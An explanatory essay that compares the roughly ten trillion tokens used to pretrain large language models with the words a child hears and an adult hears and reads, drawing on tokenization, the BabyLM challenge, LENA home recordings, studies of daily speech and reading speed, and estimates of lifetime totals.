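# Language model training data compared with the language a human hears and reads in a lifetime

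## Words, tokens and why the two learners are compared

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Developers train the largest models on roughly ten trillion (10¹³) tokens, whereas a child hears roughly a hundred million (10⁸) words while growing up and still becomes a fluent speaker. The model therefore gets about a hundred thousand times as much language as the child.

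Both figures are rough. The human figure of a hundred million words could be anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million, depending on the home and on how much the person reads, and many AI companies keep the size of their training sets secret. But no plausible correction would eliminate the gap. Researchers have used it to argue about how well each learner uses its data and whether AI developers must eventually run out of text.

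### What a language model learns to do

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The author", a model that has learned English fairly well gives "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh". *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) uses this pair to illustrate a common test of grammar, in which researchers take two sentences that differ only in grammaticality and check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

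A language model learns the rule of agreement from text, without a programmer writing it in. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The training program takes a stretch of text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. It then shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable and moves on to the next stretch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

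Some models, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead learn to predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, doubt that such models suit the study of children, because a speaker has to produce sentences as well as judge them, and these models can't produce them. Next-token prediction is better supported as a comparison with people. Its probabilities help to predict how long people take to read a word and how their brains respond to it, which suggests that people also predict upcoming words as they listen and read.

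Developers call this main stage of training pretraining because other stages follow it. In those later stages, they train the model on much smaller sets of examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The ten trillion tokens are pretraining data.

An epoch is one complete pass of training through the same text. A model trained for ten epochs on a corpus (a body of text) of 100 million words processes a billion words in total. A child hears most sentences once. This difference has led to disagreement over the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train models on about as many words as a child hears. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) why the organisers did not count repeated passes as extra text. They concede that people probably do not learn in epochs, but point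 out that the brain replays some of what it has taken in and that the usual training methods benefit greatly from repetition. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers make a strong assumption about how children learn syntax without justifying it. The third and fourth editions capped training at ten epochs.

Ten epochs multiply the count by ten at most. This matters a lot for an experiment that claims to give a model one childhood's worth of language, but little when the model has a hundred thousand childhoods' worth.

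### Words and tokens

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish between the number of distinct words in a text and the number of running words, which counts every occurrence. One of their example sentences contains "the" three times, so it has 16 running words and 14 distinct ones. The difference grows with length. Shakespeare's works contain about 884,000 running words but only about 31,000 distinct ones.

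Estimates of what a child hears count running words, so hearing "ball" five thousand times adds five thousand to the total. A total of a hundred million words heard therefore does not measure vocabulary. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank said that his figure of a million words a month included repeats. It also included talk that went on around the child, such as parents discussing a credit card bill.

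Language models do not use words as their basic units, for reasons that Jurafsky and Martin explain. Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers put no spaces between words, and specialists disagree about where words begin and end. One short Chinese sentence about a basketball player has three words by one standard and five by another. Longer texts also keep introducing new names and technical terms, so any fixed list of words would leave some out.

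Developers instead let an algorithm build a vocabulary of pieces. The best-known method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, merges them into one new piece, and repeats. Suppose the whole text is A B D C A B E C A B. The most frequent neighbours are A and B, and merging them into AB shortens the text from ten pieces to seven. The next merge joins C to AB and shortens it to five. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, the vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 pieces. Common words are then single tokens, while rare ones are still split into several.

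"Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." shows both outcomes. The sentence has five words, and it splits like this:

Chuck | Mang | ione | plays | the | fl | ug | el | horn | .

That makes ten tokens, including the full stop. The blog post that supplies the example, *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), gives nine, but its list omits "the". The word "trumpet" is a single token, while "flugelhorn" takes four.

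Ordinary prose has fewer rare words like "flugelhorn", so it averages fewer tokens per word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates them with 60 to 80. Roughly 1.3 tokens per word is a fair working figure for English, but not for other languages. Jurafsky and Martin ran a Spanish recipe sentence and its English translation through the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 14 English words became 18 tokens, while the 16 Spanish words became 33, because the training data is mostly English and so is most of the tokenizer's vocabulary. A trillion tokens of Spanish may therefore contain far fewer words than a trillion tokens of English.

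The term "word token" can be confused with a language model's token. Linguists long used it for a running word, and some still do. When Warstadt and colleagues write that children hear fewer than 100 million "word tokens" by the age of 13, they mean running words.

### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Amounts four orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 10,000, and amounts five orders apart, such as 10⁸ and 10¹³, differ by a factor of 100,000.

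An ordinary chart cannot show such a distance. If a bar one kilometre long stood for the model's tokens, the child's words would take up one centimetre, and those of a child who heard a tenth as much would take up one millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length, so the step from ten million to a hundred million is as long as the step from one trillion to ten trillion. Frank (2023) uses this scale in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* to plot words of input against age. The lines for people exposed to a lot of language and people exposed to little are roughly a factor of ten apart, and the models are several factors of ten above both.

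The scale also suits figures as rough as these, because a disagreement over a factor of two hardly moves a point. Mixing up tokens and words therefore does little harm. In his article, Frank puts the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 5 × 10¹¹ tokens; on the podcast he called the same quantity 500 billion words. That many tokens is about 375 billion words, a difference of an eighth of a step on the chart. But the scale can also make large differences look small. Three times as much language is less than half a step, though it is a great deal for a family or an AI company.

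Another reason to think in multiples is that adding ten million words to a small corpus can help a model a lot, while adding them to a huge one does next to nothing. Van Schijndel and colleagues trained 125 small networks on between 2 and 80 million words and tested their grammar. Going from 2 to 10 million words helped across the board. Doubling from 20 to 40 million helped again, but doubling from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million did not. Assuming that every further doubling would cut the error by the same percentage, they concluded that the networks would need more than ten billion tokens to reach a human level on the constructions they still got wrong.

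That forecast now looks too pessimistic, though the habit of reasoning in doublings has lasted. The forecast concerned an older type of network. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, the best entries were trained on no more than 100 million words and scored higher on the organisers' tests than a model trained on trillions.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison began in cognitive science, where researchers hoped that a machine that learns language might stand in for a child. Researchers can control which sentences a model learns from, which nobody can do with a child.

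The comparison bears on an old dispute about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on the same rules, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Language models seem to start with no constraints specific to language, so if one learned grammar from the amount of speech a child hears, Chomsky's argument would be much weaker. A model that needs ten thousand times as much is weak evidence either way, because the argument is about learning from little data.

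*Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) argues that researchers should "reverse engineer" the infant by building systems that take in what infants take in and develop as infants do. Dupoux thought the best speech recognisers of the day fell short because they learned from recordings with written transcripts, which infants don't get, and because they needed far too much data. Deep Speech 2, one of the leading recognisers, used over 10,000 hours of transcribed speech and a few billion words of text. He estimated that this was about 14 times the speech, and 240 times the words, that people address to a Mayan child in the first four years of life.

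Language models have since disposed of the first complaint, because they learn from plain text without labels. The second has become much worse.

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticized public leaderboards for ranking models by their results on language tests while ignoring how much text each model had needed. Since developers often reported that amount in gigabytes, he converted it to words, assuming 4.7 characters to an English word plus one for the space or punctuation mark after it. He put BERT's training text at 3.3 billion words and that of T5, a Google model released a year later, at 750 gigabytes, or about 130 billion words. A person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. T5 scored more than 20 percentage points higher than BERT on a leading test, and he attributed the jump mainly to scale, since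 the two designs were much alike. He wrote that the winning designs might work well only with far more data than any human gets, in which case the field might be heading in the wrong direction. He asked for leaderboards with fixed training texts, some of them under 100 million words. The BabyLM challenge did much of this three years later.

In a 2023 article, Frank called the difference the "data gap" and put it at up to five orders of magnitude for children. He also described a worry in the AI industry that developers may run out of good text as models grow. He suggested that they could learn to make better use of the text they have, perhaps by studying how children learn.

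Some researchers doubt that language models can tell us much about children. Bazin and colleagues point out that linguists study the human mind while engineers study computational systems, so applying results from one to the other requires assumptions that researchers rarely examine.

### From the gap to an answer

One of two questions to come out of this history is which learner makes better use of its data. If both had learned the same things, the answer would be the child, by a factor as large as the gap in data. But a chatbot that writes software and answers questions about tax law has not learned the same things as a twelve-year-old.

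The other question is whether AI must run out of data. If every better model needs several times more text than the last, the finite amount of human writing limits how far models can improve. Humans look like a counterexample. They reach adult competence on something like 10⁸ words, so there must be a way of learning that needs far less text than the present one. But the human example doesn't show whether engineers can find it or where they should look.

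Comparing the two learners takes several steps, and an early mistake affects the later ones. Researchers first estimate how much language each learner receives. They get the human figure by recording some families for limited periods and extrapolating over years, and the model figure from whatever companies publish or leak. They then have to decide whether the two counts measure the same sort of thing, since a toddler who hears "ball" is often looking at one. They can compare sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level on a stated task, only after settling this, and the result depends heavily on the task they choose.

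Frank offers three possible explanations for any advantage the child still has: what evolution built in before birth, what the senses add to the words, and people talking with children and responding to them. Which explanation is right matters for the question about data limits, which comes last. Engineers might copy a better learning procedure, but an advantage that rests on millions of years of evolution would be much harder to reproduce, so it would be less help to a developer who is short of text.

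## How many words a child hears

The usual estimate is that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Warstadt and colleagues used this range to decide how much text a BabyLM entry could train on, rounding the upper end to 100 million words. The range is extrapolated from recordings of single days in the first four years of life, on the assumption that later years are similar.

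### Sampled hours

The oldest method is to visit a family, record for an hour or so, and transcribe what people say. *Effects of Time-Varying Parent Input on Children’s Language Outcomes* draws on recordings of 64 Chicago families, whom researchers visited every four months while the child was between 14 and 58 months old. At each visit they filmed 90 minutes of ordinary life, and they transcribed everything the child and the main caregiver said. Transcripts like these preserve the words, and a reader can usually work out whom they were meant for. But the twelve visits add up to only 18 hours per child over almost four years, and the transcripts cover only two people in the household.

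Researchers estimate the daily total by multiplying the words per minute in the sample by the length of the child's day. *Quantity and Diversity* (Montag, Jones and Smith, 2018) gathers estimates made this way. In these estimates, the average is 20,000 to 38,000 words a day addressed to the child, and individual children hear from 2,000 to 50,000.

Those averages are probably too high. All-day recordings in English-speaking homes, which pick up every adult word near the child, average between 12,000 and 18,000 words a day. Speech addressed to the child is only part of that, so it can hardly average 20,000 or more. One likely reason for the difference is that people talk more when a researcher is in the room. Another is that the American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who ran the best-known sampling study, usually recorded in the early evening. Later all-day recordings showed that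 families talk much more then than at other times.

### One house, recorded all day

The opposite approach is to follow one child almost continuously. Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, recorded sound and video in every room of one boy's home from his birth until he was three. When he was 9 to 24 months old, they recorded about ten hours a day, roughly 70% of the time he was awake. Automatic transcription was less than 20% accurate on such recordings, so they transcribed nearly 90% of these recordings by hand, using purpose-built software. The transcripts include only speech from rooms within the boy's hearing and contain about 8 million words, some of them his own.

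If the missing hours were like the recorded ones, the total would be closer to 13 million. Over 15 months that is about 850,000 words a month, or 28,000 a day. This is roughly twice the average from all-day recordings in other homes, so the boy seems to have lived in a talkative household. Frank later cited this project as one of two sources for his upper bound of a million words a month.

In the same project, Roy and colleagues found that how often the boy heard a word helped predict when he first said it, especially if the word was a noun. Whether he had heard it in a distinctive place, at a distinctive time of day or in a distinctive kind of conversation was a better predictor. Two children who hear the same number of words may therefore have quite different chances to learn.

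### Recorders that a child wears

Most recent figures come from LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a system made by an American non-profit organisation of the same name. The child wears a small recorder in the front pocket of a special vest or shirt for up to 16 hours. Software cuts the recording into segments and labels each one as a man, a woman, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping speech, television or other electronic sound, noise, or silence. In the segments labelled as a man or a woman, it picks out the consonants and vowels and uses them to estimate the number of words, without recognising the words themselves.

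The count includes a lot of speech that was not meant for the child, because any adult within about three metres contributes to it, even one talking on the phone. It excludes television and the talk of brothers, sisters and friends. LENA's *Adult Words*, a guide for users, explains that the system also skips words where voices overlap, and that it usually treats singing to background music as overlap.

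LENA defends the rule on overlap by arguing that a baby may be unable to follow speech in a noisy room anyway. *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss*, which includes a small Danish test of the system, takes a similar view, because children need speech to stand out from the background more clearly than adults do. But it also raises a problem with how researchers check the system. LENA's guide for human transcribers tells them to skip noisy and overlapping stretches too, even where they can make out the words. If people and software follow the same rules about what to ignore, they are likely to agree.

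This may partly explain why LENA reports 98% agreement between its totals and those of professional transcribers. In their systematic review, *Accuracy of the Language Environment Analysis System Segmentation and Metrics*, Cristia, Bulgarelli and Bergelson (2020) found only a few scattered independent reports on the system's accuracy. When outside researchers counted the words in samples from 23 families by hand, LENA's count was 47% too high on average. That is about a sixth of a step on a logarithmic scale where each step is a factor of ten.

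### From one day to twelve years

The range of 2 to 7 million words a year comes from a LENA study of 329 English-speaking families in Denver, which Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017. The children were between two months and four years old, and they heard an average of about 12,300 adult words in the 12 hours analyzed from each recording day, or 4.5 million a year. The average was somewhat higher in the first few months and then stayed roughly level up to age four, which makes it easier to estimate a total over several years.

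In *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, Brushe, Lynch and colleagues (2020) recorded 227 six-month-old babies and measured an average of 16,846 words a day. That is about a third more than in Denver, nearly all of it because the Australian recordings were longer, at 16 hours. The Australian babies heard 1,052 words an hour, and Denver babies of the same age heard 1,041. This close agreement is good evidence that the hourly rate is about right for families like these, at least as LENA measures it.

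It is less clear how many hours to multiply the hourly rate by. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* reports infant recordings that averaged 15.4 hours, or 9.1 hours with naps removed. The Australian and Denver rates are averages over the whole recording, including any talk near a sleeping baby. Multiplying a waking-hours rate by the length of the whole recording would overstate the daily word count by about 70%.

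One of the Australian babies heard 2,958 words on the recording day and another heard 39,583, 13 times as many. Each count covers a single day, and Brushe and colleagues had asked parents to choose one when the child was not ill or in child care. When 107 British children wore recorders on three separate days, about half of the variation in the counts was between days in the same family. A baby who heard 3,000 words on the recording day probably heard more on many other days, so children must differ by a smaller factor over several years than on a single day.

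A child who hears words at the Denver rate of 1,041 an hour for 12 hours a day would hear about 12,500 words a day and 4.6 million a year. At that rate, the child would have heard 23 million words by age five and 55 million by age twelve. The low and high cases in the table are based on 2 and 7 million words a year. The outer rows use the bounds in Frank's article, which are 100,000 and one million words a month.

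| Case | Words a day | Words a year | Total by age 5 | Total by age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower bound | 3,300 | 1.2 million | 6 million | 14 million |
| Low | 5,500 | 2 million | 10 million | 24 million |
| Middle | 12,500 | 4.6 million | 23 million | 55 million |
| High | 19,000 | 7 million | 35 million | 84 million |
| Frank's upper bound | 33,000 | 12 million | 60 million | 144 million |

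The totals for age five are much better supported than those for age twelve. Gilkerson and colleagues left out recordings of children over four because nobody had validated LENA beyond that age, so about two thirds of each twelve-year total is extrapolation. A ten-year-old spends much of the day in a classroom with one adult and perhaps thirty children, and a good part of what she hears comes from friends, whose words LENA would not count. She may hear more than a toddler or less, and recordings of toddlers can't show which.

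Even in the early years, the amount of talk a child hears can fall in some families. Brushe, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, followed the Australian children for another half-year. Between 6 and 18 months, the daily word count barely changed where the mother had a university degree, but fell by about 4,200 words, or a quarter, where she had no qualification beyond school.

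### The 30-million-word gap

The best-known claim about how much children hear is that poor children hear 30 million fewer words than rich ones by the age of four. It comes from a 1995 study by Hart and Risley, who recorded 42 families in Kansas for one hour a month. By their count, children in professional families heard 2,150 words an hour, children in working-class families 1,250, and children in families on welfare 620. The difference between the first and last groups, 1,530 words an hour, comes to about 31 million words over four years of 14-hour days.

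A ten-year follow-up linked the differences to the children's vocabulary and to their school results in third grade, and governments and charities set up programmes to get parents talking. But the figure rests on very little evidence. Only six of the families were on welfare, and the recordings covered a talkative hour with an observer in the room, which Hart and Risley treated as typical of the whole day. If being watched made professional parents talk more and poor parents talk less, extrapolating from that hour would have turned a small distortion into millions of words.

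Sperry and colleagues challenged the finding with their own study, which Brushe and colleagues summarise. Sperry's team filmed and transcribed speech around 42 children aged 18 to 48 months in five American communities, each poor, working-class or middle-class. The amount the main caregivers said to the child did not vary consistently with class, and caregivers in some of the poor and working-class communities said more than those in the middle-class ones.

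Golinkoff and colleagues defended the older work. According to *Socio-Economic Status and Language Development in Hearing Loss*, which reviews the dispute, they argued that researchers should include a high-income group and look at the quality of the speech addressed to children rather than at speech that children overhear. The first point is fair, since Hart and Risley's gap was between welfare and professional families, and Sperry studied no community above the middle class. The review nevertheless concludes that there is no massive word gap in many populations.

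The larger LENA samples support an intermediate estimate of the gap. In Denver, children of mothers with a college degree heard about 4 million more words by the age of four than children of mothers who had not finished high school. The Denver data showed a gap of 30 million words only between the 2% of families who talked most and the 2% who talked least. In Australia, there was no meaningful difference by the mother's education at 6 or 12 months, but by 18 months the children of graduates heard 3,851 more words a day, or about 30% more.

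The gap by mother's education is probably real but much smaller than the famous number, and word counts differ far more within each group than between them. At six months, the Australian babies of less educated mothers heard between 2,958 and 37,397 words on the recording day, and the babies of graduates heard between 3,795 and 39,583. Knowing a mother's education would therefore hardly help predict her baby's count.

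### Speech meant for somebody else

Hart and Risley's figures are for speech addressed to the child, while LENA's include everything adults say nearby. Hart and Risley reported that in American homes, between half and three quarters of the utterances around children of 11 to 18 months included speech to the child, so counting only directed speech would cut the total by a quarter to a half. Bergelson et al. (2019) pooled day-long recordings of North American children and found that the share of speech directed to the child grows with age, because adults say less to each other in the child's hearing. Frank took his lower bound of 100,000 words a month from their work.

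In other places, it matters much more whether a count includes overheard speech. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech addressed to children can vary by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) reports on infants learning Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, in a community where adults seldom talk to babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing other people. Counting only directed speech would put these children's exposure close to zero, which cannot be right, since they learn the language. Word counts do not measure how much a child learns from an overheard word compared with one addressed to the child.

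LENA's word counts may not be reliable in such a village. Its developer warns that they may be less accurate in languages other than English, which differ in their sounds and in the number of syllables in a typical word. LENA would also miss the speech of older children, who may do much of the talking to babies in places where they do much of the childcare. *ALICE*, a free program that estimates words, syllables and speech sounds from day-long recordings, is an attempt to do better. Its developers worked with recordings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Argentina, from a Tseltal community, and from speakers of Yélî Dnye on a remote island in Papua New Guinea. There are no large samples from such places yet, so the range of 2 to 7 million words a year describes English-speaking families in rich countries and may be a poor guide to anyone else.

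### Picture books and television

LENA's totals already include most of the words children hear from books, because they count adults talking near the child, including those reading aloud. A parent who reads a 500-word picture book every evening from birth would read the child about 900,000 words by the age of five, or 4% of the middle case in the table.

Books add variety to the words a child hears. In their 2018 paper, Montag and colleagues analysed 6.5 million words of speech to American children under five from CHILDES, a shared archive of transcripts. A child who hears 18,000 words a day would hear about that many in a year. "You" occurs about 309,000 times in the sample, while "snowboard" and "bronze" each occur once. The most frequent 1% of the distinct words make up 82% of the total. A child who hears twice as much of this kind of talk mostly hears the same words twice as often. *The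 Words Children Hear* compares 100 picture books with a matched sample of speech to children and finds more distinct words in the books. Two children who hear the same total could therefore hear quite different numbers of distinct words, depending on how much of the total comes from books.

Television could add far more words than picture books. LENA leaves it out of its word counts, even for a family that has it on all day. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, so two hours of television with talking half the time contain about 9,000 words. That is nearly three quarters of what the middle child in the table hears from adults in a day. A toddler probably learns much less from these words than from her father's, and may not be listening, but it would be odd to leave them out for a ten-year-old who follows the plot. Children also begin to read for themselves in these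 years, though reading adds most to the total later, in people who read a great deal through adolescence and adulthood.

### Errors of two and errors of ten

Most of the possible errors in these totals would change them by a factor of two at most. LENA's miscounting might inflate a total by half. Confusing waking hours with recorded hours adds 70%, and including television might add about as much for an older child. Counting only speech addressed to the child would remove up to half the total in an American home. These errors multiply, so three overestimates of 50% would more than triple the total. But there is no reason to expect all the errors to go in the same direction, since leaving out television and overlapping speech makes the count too low, while LENA's tendency to overcount makes it too high.

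Estimates differ by a factor of ten only when they describe different children or use different definitions. Frank's bounds are that far apart because one describes a talkative home and the other a quiet one. Counting only speech directed at the child could lower the figure by another factor of ten in a community where adults rarely speak to babies. The upper end is less uncertain because speaking rate and waking hours limit it. At 150 words a minute, a child who heard speech without a pause for 14 hours a day would hear 126,000 words a day, and about 550 million by the age of twelve. Even this unrealistic maximum is only four times Frank's upper bound.

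## How many words an adult has heard and read

An ordinary literate person has probably heard and read a little under 200 million words by age 20 and about 700 million by 60. These totals depend on guesses about how long people spend reading and watching television, so they are less certain than the figures for early childhood. The upper limits are more certain than the totals, as they are for children.

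### Three people with one source of language

To estimate how many different words an adult could have come across, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, needed the total number of words, counting repeats. They imagined three people, one who gets all her language from conversation, one from television, and one from reading.

The talker's total is based on recordings of students who spoke about 16,000 words a day. On the assumption that people hear as many words as they speak, the total is 16,000 × 2 × 365.25, or 11.7 million words a year. The viewer's total comes from the subtitles of BBC1, the most popular British public channel, which contain about 27.3 million words a year. The reader reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day, every day of the year.

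| Person | Words a day | Words a year | Total by 20 | Total by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talker | 32,000 | 11.7 million | 234 million | 700 million |
| Viewer | 75,000 | 27.3 million | 545 million | 1.64 billion |
| Reader | 288,000 | 105 million | 2.1 billion | 6.3 billion |

All three totals start at birth. This matters most for the reader, whose total at 20 would fall from 2.1 billion words to about 1.5 billion if the count started at six. Even counted from birth, her total at 60 is less than a thousandth of ten trillion tokens.

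The figures for the viewer and the reader are upper limits on the words that television or reading could supply. BBC1 broadcasts for about 20 hours a day, and Brysbaert and colleagues concede that nobody could watch all of it. Its subtitles average about 3,700 words an hour, or 62 a minute, which is less than half the speed of continuous speech because much of the airtime is music, action or silence.

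The talker's total differs from the others because half of it is her own speech. If only words heard or read count as language exposure, she gets 5.8 million words a year, 117 million by the age of 20 and 351 million by 60. Counting her own speech is odd even for Brysbaert and colleagues' purpose, since nobody comes across a new word by saying it. Their formula for the number of distinct words gives 84,000 for a 20-year-old talker, but would give about 57,000 if it counted only the words she hears.

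Counting from birth is less of a problem than it looks if the count excludes the talker's own speech. A newborn says nothing, but in the middle case a young child hears about 12,500 words a day, not far below 16,000.

### How much people say in a day

The figure of 16,000 spoken words a day comes from *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl et al., 2007). The 396 participants wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds about every 13 minutes, without their knowing when. The researchers counted the words each participant spoke and scaled the count up to a waking day of 17 hours. Someone who averages eight words per recording says 960 an hour, or 16,320 a day. The method uses only recordings made while the person was awake but assumes that every adult sleeps seven hours, so the result is about 6% too high for someone who sleeps eight.

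All the participants were college students, and 87% of the data came from Austin, Texas. A much larger replication, *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025), pooled 22 newer samples from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Its 2,197 participants were between 10 and 94 years old and spoke an average of 12,792 words a day. The median was lower, at 11,013, because a few very talkative people pulled the average up.

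Age made a large difference. People aged 25 to 64 spoke about 16,900 words a day, compared with 12,200 for those aged 18 to 24, 9,500 for those 65 and over, and 8,900 for adolescents. The study was designed to measure the difference between men and women, which was small by comparison, with women speaking about 1,400 more words a day on average.

As with children recorded for a single day, people probably differ much less in how much they speak over a lifetime than short recordings suggest. The quietest participant spoke an estimated 62 words a day and the most talkative 124,134, but the second figure is hardly credible because it would require 122 words a minute for 17 hours without a pause. Tidwell and colleagues had less than three hours of sound from the average participant, spread over a few days, so one long story told while the recorder was running could add a great deal to someone's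 estimated total.

People may also be talking less than they used to. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl, who both worked on the replication, compared samples recorded between 2005 and 2019 and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year. The average went from 16,632 words a day in 2005 to 11,900 in 2019, according to *Members in the Media*, the Association for Psychological Science's digest of press coverage. *New paper* (2026), a notice from Pfeifer's university, UMKC, puts the total decline at about 28%.

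Part of this decline may reflect differences in participants' ages between years. Two samples from 2015 to 2017 contained 410 people aged 65 and over, who speak far less than the middle-aged. The samples completed by 2007 contained only 60 people, nearly all of working age. Age differences are a weaker explanation for the fall among people under 25, whose word count dropped by 452 a year. Mehl gave that figure in an interview with Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, and added that people may have made up the loss by texting. If so, people now read some of the words they would once have heard, and the total may not have fallen.

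The decline would not change a lifetime total much. Hearing 16,632 words a day instead of 11,900 for 60 years would add about 100 million words, or about a seventh of the central estimate for age 60.

All these figures count words spoken, but language exposure depends on words heard. If people only talked in pairs, each word would be heard once, so people would on average hear as many words as they speak. In a group of five, each word has four listeners, so people on average hear more than they speak. The figure of 12,792 words a day is therefore probably an underestimate of what the average person hears in conversation.

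### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, since fiction uses shorter words. Both averages are below the 300 words a minute that textbooks gave for years as the normal speed. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Children, old people and people reading in a second language are slower.

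The figure of 300 words a minute comes in large part from tests with short, easy texts. In a 1901 experiment, 20 university students read single pages of an interesting novel at their normal pace, and their speeds were 321 and 355 words a minute. A test that researchers used widely in the following decades gave students less than two minutes to read paragraphs written for schoolchildren. In tests with passages from college textbooks, speeds were about 250 words a minute or less. At 238 words a minute, the reader who never stops would read 83 million words a year instead of 105 million, and 5 billion by the age of 60.

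The eyes also limit reading speed. They take in about seven letters clearly each time they rest on the page, and they rest about four times a second. That makes 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word and its space take up the width of six letters. A person who glances through a news site at twice that speed has not read all of it, so the pages someone opens can contain far more words than she reads.

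People take in words much faster by reading than by listening. An average reader reads about 14,300 words of non-fiction in an hour. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, or 8,400 to 10,800 an hour. An hour of BBC1 contains about 3,700 words, so an hour of reading provides as many words as almost four hours of television.

### Other published totals

Frank put the upper bound for a literate 20-year-old at about 400 million words. Speech accounts for 240 million of them, at a million words a month for 20 years. The rest come from reading two or three 100,000-word books a week for 10 to 15 years. At Brysbaert's average speed, a book of that length takes seven hours, so even two a week means reading for two hours a day from childhood. Frank was describing a keen reader from a talkative home, and he noted that someone who read constantly could exceed the total.

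Another published figure is almost as high, but it is meant to describe the average person. In a footnote to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) cite Levy and colleagues (2012) for the claim that an average person of college age has experienced about 350 million words. The footnote does not explain how Levy and colleagues arrived at that figure. An upper bound and an average can hardly be this close if both count the same thing, so it helps to add up a total from its parts and see what 350 million words would require.

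### A central estimate

The estimate below is for an ordinary literate adult in a rich country. It assumes round numbers for hours of television and reading, which readers can replace with their own.

- The person hears 12,800 words of live speech a day at every age. This is the average from the replication, and also close to what young children in Denver heard from adults. At 150 words a minute, it is about 85 minutes of other people's talk.
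- She watches two hours of television or video a day from the age of five, at the BBC1 rate of 3,700 words an hour.
- She reads for an hour a day from the age of ten, at 238 words a minute. The hour includes schoolwork, messages, news, work documents and books.

| Source | Words a year | By 20 | By 40 | By 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live talk | 4.7 million | 95 million | 185 million | 280 million |
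| Television and video | 2.7 million | 40 million | 95 million | 150 million |
| Reading | 5.2 million | 50 million | 155 million | 260 million |
| Total | 12.6 million | 185 million | 435 million | 690 million |

Live talk is the largest source at every age in the table and makes up half the total at 20, mainly because it starts ten years before reading. Once all three sources have started, reading adds the most words each year, though it takes only an hour a day.

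The talk figure is probably too low for anyone who has spent years in classrooms. A pupil whose teacher talks for two hours each school day at 150 words a minute hears 18,000 words a day, or about 40 million over twelve years of 190 school days each. Some of these words may already be counted in the 12,800 a day, but if none were, the total at 20 would be about 225 million. The reading total at 20 is slightly too high, because a ten-year-old reads more slowly than an adult.

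To reach 350 million words by the age of 20, the person in the table would have to read for more than four hours a day from the age of ten, or hear nearly three times as much talk as assumed. Some students do one or the other, and many do some of each, but 350 million seems high for an average. The figure would look more reasonable if Levy and colleagues had counted the person's own speech, as Brysbaert and colleagues did.

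The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total by 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 690 million |
| Hears half as much live talk | 550 million |
| Hears twice as much live talk | 970 million |
| Watches no television or video | 540 million |
| Watches four hours a day | 840 million |
| Never reads | 430 million |
| Reads for two hours a day | 950 million |
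| Reads for four hours a day | 1.5 billion |

Reading causes the largest differences in how many words people take in. An extra hour of reading a day adds 5.2 million words a year, whereas an extra hour of television adds 1.4 million. Some adults read nothing, while an editor, or a lawyer who also reads novels, may read for four or more hours a day. By 60, an adult who reads for four hours a day has taken in more than three times as many words as one who never reads. Differences in television or conversation would have to be extraordinarily large to have the same effect.

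None of these changes moves the total much more than a factor of two from the central estimate, but extreme cases differ more. Someone who hears 100,000 words a month, Frank's lower bound, and never reads has taken in only 24 million words by age 20 and 72 million by 60. Such a person can still hold a conversation and learn the rules of a new game. The reader who never stops has about nine times the central total at 60.

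### New words in later life

Adults keep learning words, though slowly compared with the amount of language they hear and read. Brysbaert and colleagues measured vocabulary with an online quiz that 221,268 people took. Each person saw 67 real words and 33 invented ones and marked the ones they knew, and the researchers lowered the scores of people who claimed to know invented words. They used a list of 61,800 words, counting "display" and "displayed" as one. The median American 20-year-old knew about 42,000 of them, and the median 60-year-old about 48,200.

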